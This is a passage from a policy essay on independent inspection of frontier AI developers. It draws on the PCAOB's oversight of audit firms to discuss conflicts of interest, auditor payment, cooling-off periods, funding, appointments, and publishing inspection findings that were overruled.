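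This doesn't completely clear the PCAOB. EY may have counted on winning some disputes when it made its forecast. Inspectors may also have raised fewer points because, during their inspections, Congress was considering abolishing the PCAOB and the SEC had just forced out the board's chair. Nobody has published evidence that such pressure influenced the inspectors, and they would find it hard to notice its effect on their own work.

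The simplest test would be to compare the draft reports with the final ones. If the drafts contained many more findings, someone would have to explain why they were dropped. If the numbers matched, an independent team could reread some of the 2025 files and look for faults the inspectors had missed or ignored. Kramer suggests that the audit committees of the firms' clients ask to see the confidential material. Congress might be able to demand it too.

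On the public evidence, better auditing probably explains part of the fall, and findings were probably not removed on a large scale after the new Board took office, at least at EY. It is still unclear how much of the rest comes from changes in which audits were selected or from more lenient inspectors.

### Conflicts of interest in AI inspection

An inspector of AI developers would be more exposed to all these pressures. Few people can judge a frontier model's tests, and most of them work or have worked at the developers. An inspectorate would have trouble finding competent staff without hiring from this group, but those hires would then be examining former colleagues and, quite possibly, future employers.

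Many of these experts also own shares in AI companies. Suppose an inspector holds $2 million of Developer A's shares, and stopping a release would lower their value by 3 percent. Stopping it would cost the inspector $60,000. Shares in a competitor would create the opposite temptation, because the inspector could profit from a delay at Developer A. Selling all such shares would remove both problems, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell at short notice.

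Payment is a separate problem if private auditors do the work, because the developer is likely to choose and pay them. For an auditor, the expected cost of reporting an unwelcome finding is roughly

p × m × f × n

where p is the increase in the probability of losing the client, f is the annual fee, m is the share of the fee that is profit, and n is the number of years the auditor expected to keep the client. With a fee of $1 million, a 20 percent margin, five years and a 30 percent higher chance of dismissal, honesty costs $300,000. If an overseer would catch a weak audit one time in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $3 million to outweigh this. The figures are invented, but small AI auditors with only one or two large clients would have even more to lose.

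The White House accord asks developers to engage outside auditors, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. For example, a firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then assess them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter entry requirements, but the criticism is accurate.

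An unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer if it can only get access by invitation. METR's worries about its Hugging Face report and Anthropic's control over the later redactions both illustrate this. A legal right of access, like the ones the PCAOB has to audit firms and the EU's AI Office has to models, would remove this dependence better than any rule about fees.

A public inspector with guaranteed access would still answer to a government. Governments want AI companies to invest in their countries, buy their models and compete with foreign rivals, so officials may dislike an inspector who delays a release. A government could also use inspections to punish a developer that criticised it or refused to work for its army. Protection from political interference therefore matters to developers as well as to people who want strict inspections.

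### The remedies Brundage and colleagues propose

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and observe cooling-off periods when they move between developers and audit work, in either direction. They also call for urgent study of ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess or certify AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, so they know the problems at first hand, but the proposed rules would also apply to some of them.

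| Proposed remedy | What it would help with | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of financial ties | Hidden shareholdings and side contracts | The temptation itself |
| Standard terms of engagement | Developers shopping for a lenient auditor or a narrow audit | Informal pressure during the audit |
| Cooling-off periods in both directions | Auditors who court a future employer or protect a former one | Friendships; an even smaller pool of experts |
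| Payment that doesn't depend on the developer | Fear of losing a client | Influence by whoever controls the money |
| A PCAOB-style overseer of auditors | Careless or compliant auditors | Capture of the overseer |

Disclosure takes little effort and should come first, but it mostly helps readers discount a biased auditor's opinion without giving them an unbiased one. It would be safer to ban anyone who decides whether to publish a finding about a developer from owning shares in any AI developer.

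Changing how auditors are paid would help more. If the overseer assigned an auditor to each developer for a fixed term and paid the auditor from a common fund, the auditor couldn't lose the contract over a harsh report, and p in the formula would be close to zero. The developer could no longer choose an auditor it trusts with its secrets, but it could keep the right to object to a particular auditor for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor.

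The overseer is the least certain part of the proposal. It would be a private non-profit like the PCAOB, but the SEC was still able to replace almost all of the PCAOB's board and cut board members' pay. Being private helps an overseer recruit, but its independence depends on who can dismiss its leaders and who approves its budget.

### Money, appointments, moves between jobs and overruled findings

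A government could fund the inspections through taxes or a levy on developers. Taxes avoid making the inspectorate depend on developers for money, but they let politicians cut its budget every year. A levy like the PCAOB's fee is steadier, as long as a fixed formula sets each developer's share and no developer can withhold it. Setting the levy for several years at a time would make it harder for anyone to punish an unwelcome finding with a budget cut, but the government then couldn't quickly shrink an inspectorate that had become wasteful.

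Appointments involve a similar trade-off. If one official appoints and can dismiss all the leaders, voters know whom to blame, but that official can quickly replace them all. A government could instead divide the appointments among several bodies, such as the executive, the legislature and a scientific academy, and give the leaders fixed terms that end in different years. With five seats and one vacancy a year, a new government would need three years to choose a majority. In the United States, the courts might not allow strong protection against dismissal, as the PCAOB's case showed. The law could at least require whoever dismisses a leader to publish the reason, so the public would notice if the dismissal followed a dispute over a finding.

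The length of a ban on inspectors joining an inspected company should depend on how long their inside information stays useful. An inspection plan is worthless after a year or so, so a 12-month wait would remove most of the improper advantage. It would also keep most of the expertise in use, because skill lasts much longer. If KPMG had needed to wait that long for Sweet and Holder, the 2015 list would have been out of date, and Holder would still have been outside the firm when Wada phoned her in March 2016. The wait wouldn't have stopped him from phoning her again in 2017, so it can't replace strict control over who sees the plan.

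Inspectors hired from a developer could start at once but stay away from that developer's files for two years. With half a dozen leading developers, they could still inspect the others. Longer bans on all inspection work would protect independence better, but few experts would accept them unless the inspectorate paid them while they waited, and even then the bans would keep scarce experts from useful work.

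The last choice concerns findings that inspectors propose and their superiors remove. An inspectorate could publish three numbers with each report: how many findings the inspectors drafted, how many they withdrew after the developer replied, and how many the leadership removed over the inspectors' objection. For the findings removed by the leadership, it could also give the reason and name the officials involved, leaving out any detail that would help an attacker. Publishing these numbers in EY's report would have answered most of Kramer's questions.

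Publishing this would sometimes be unfair to a developer, because an overruled finding may be wrong and readers will remember it anyway. Leaders who want to avoid embarrassment could also pressure inspectors before they write anything down, which would keep the influence out of the published numbers and make it harder to trace. An inspectorate could limit the unfairness by publishing the reasons but not the accusation. Early pressure is harder to prevent, and the best check is probably to have an outside team reread a few randomly chosen files each year and report any serious fault that never reached a draft.
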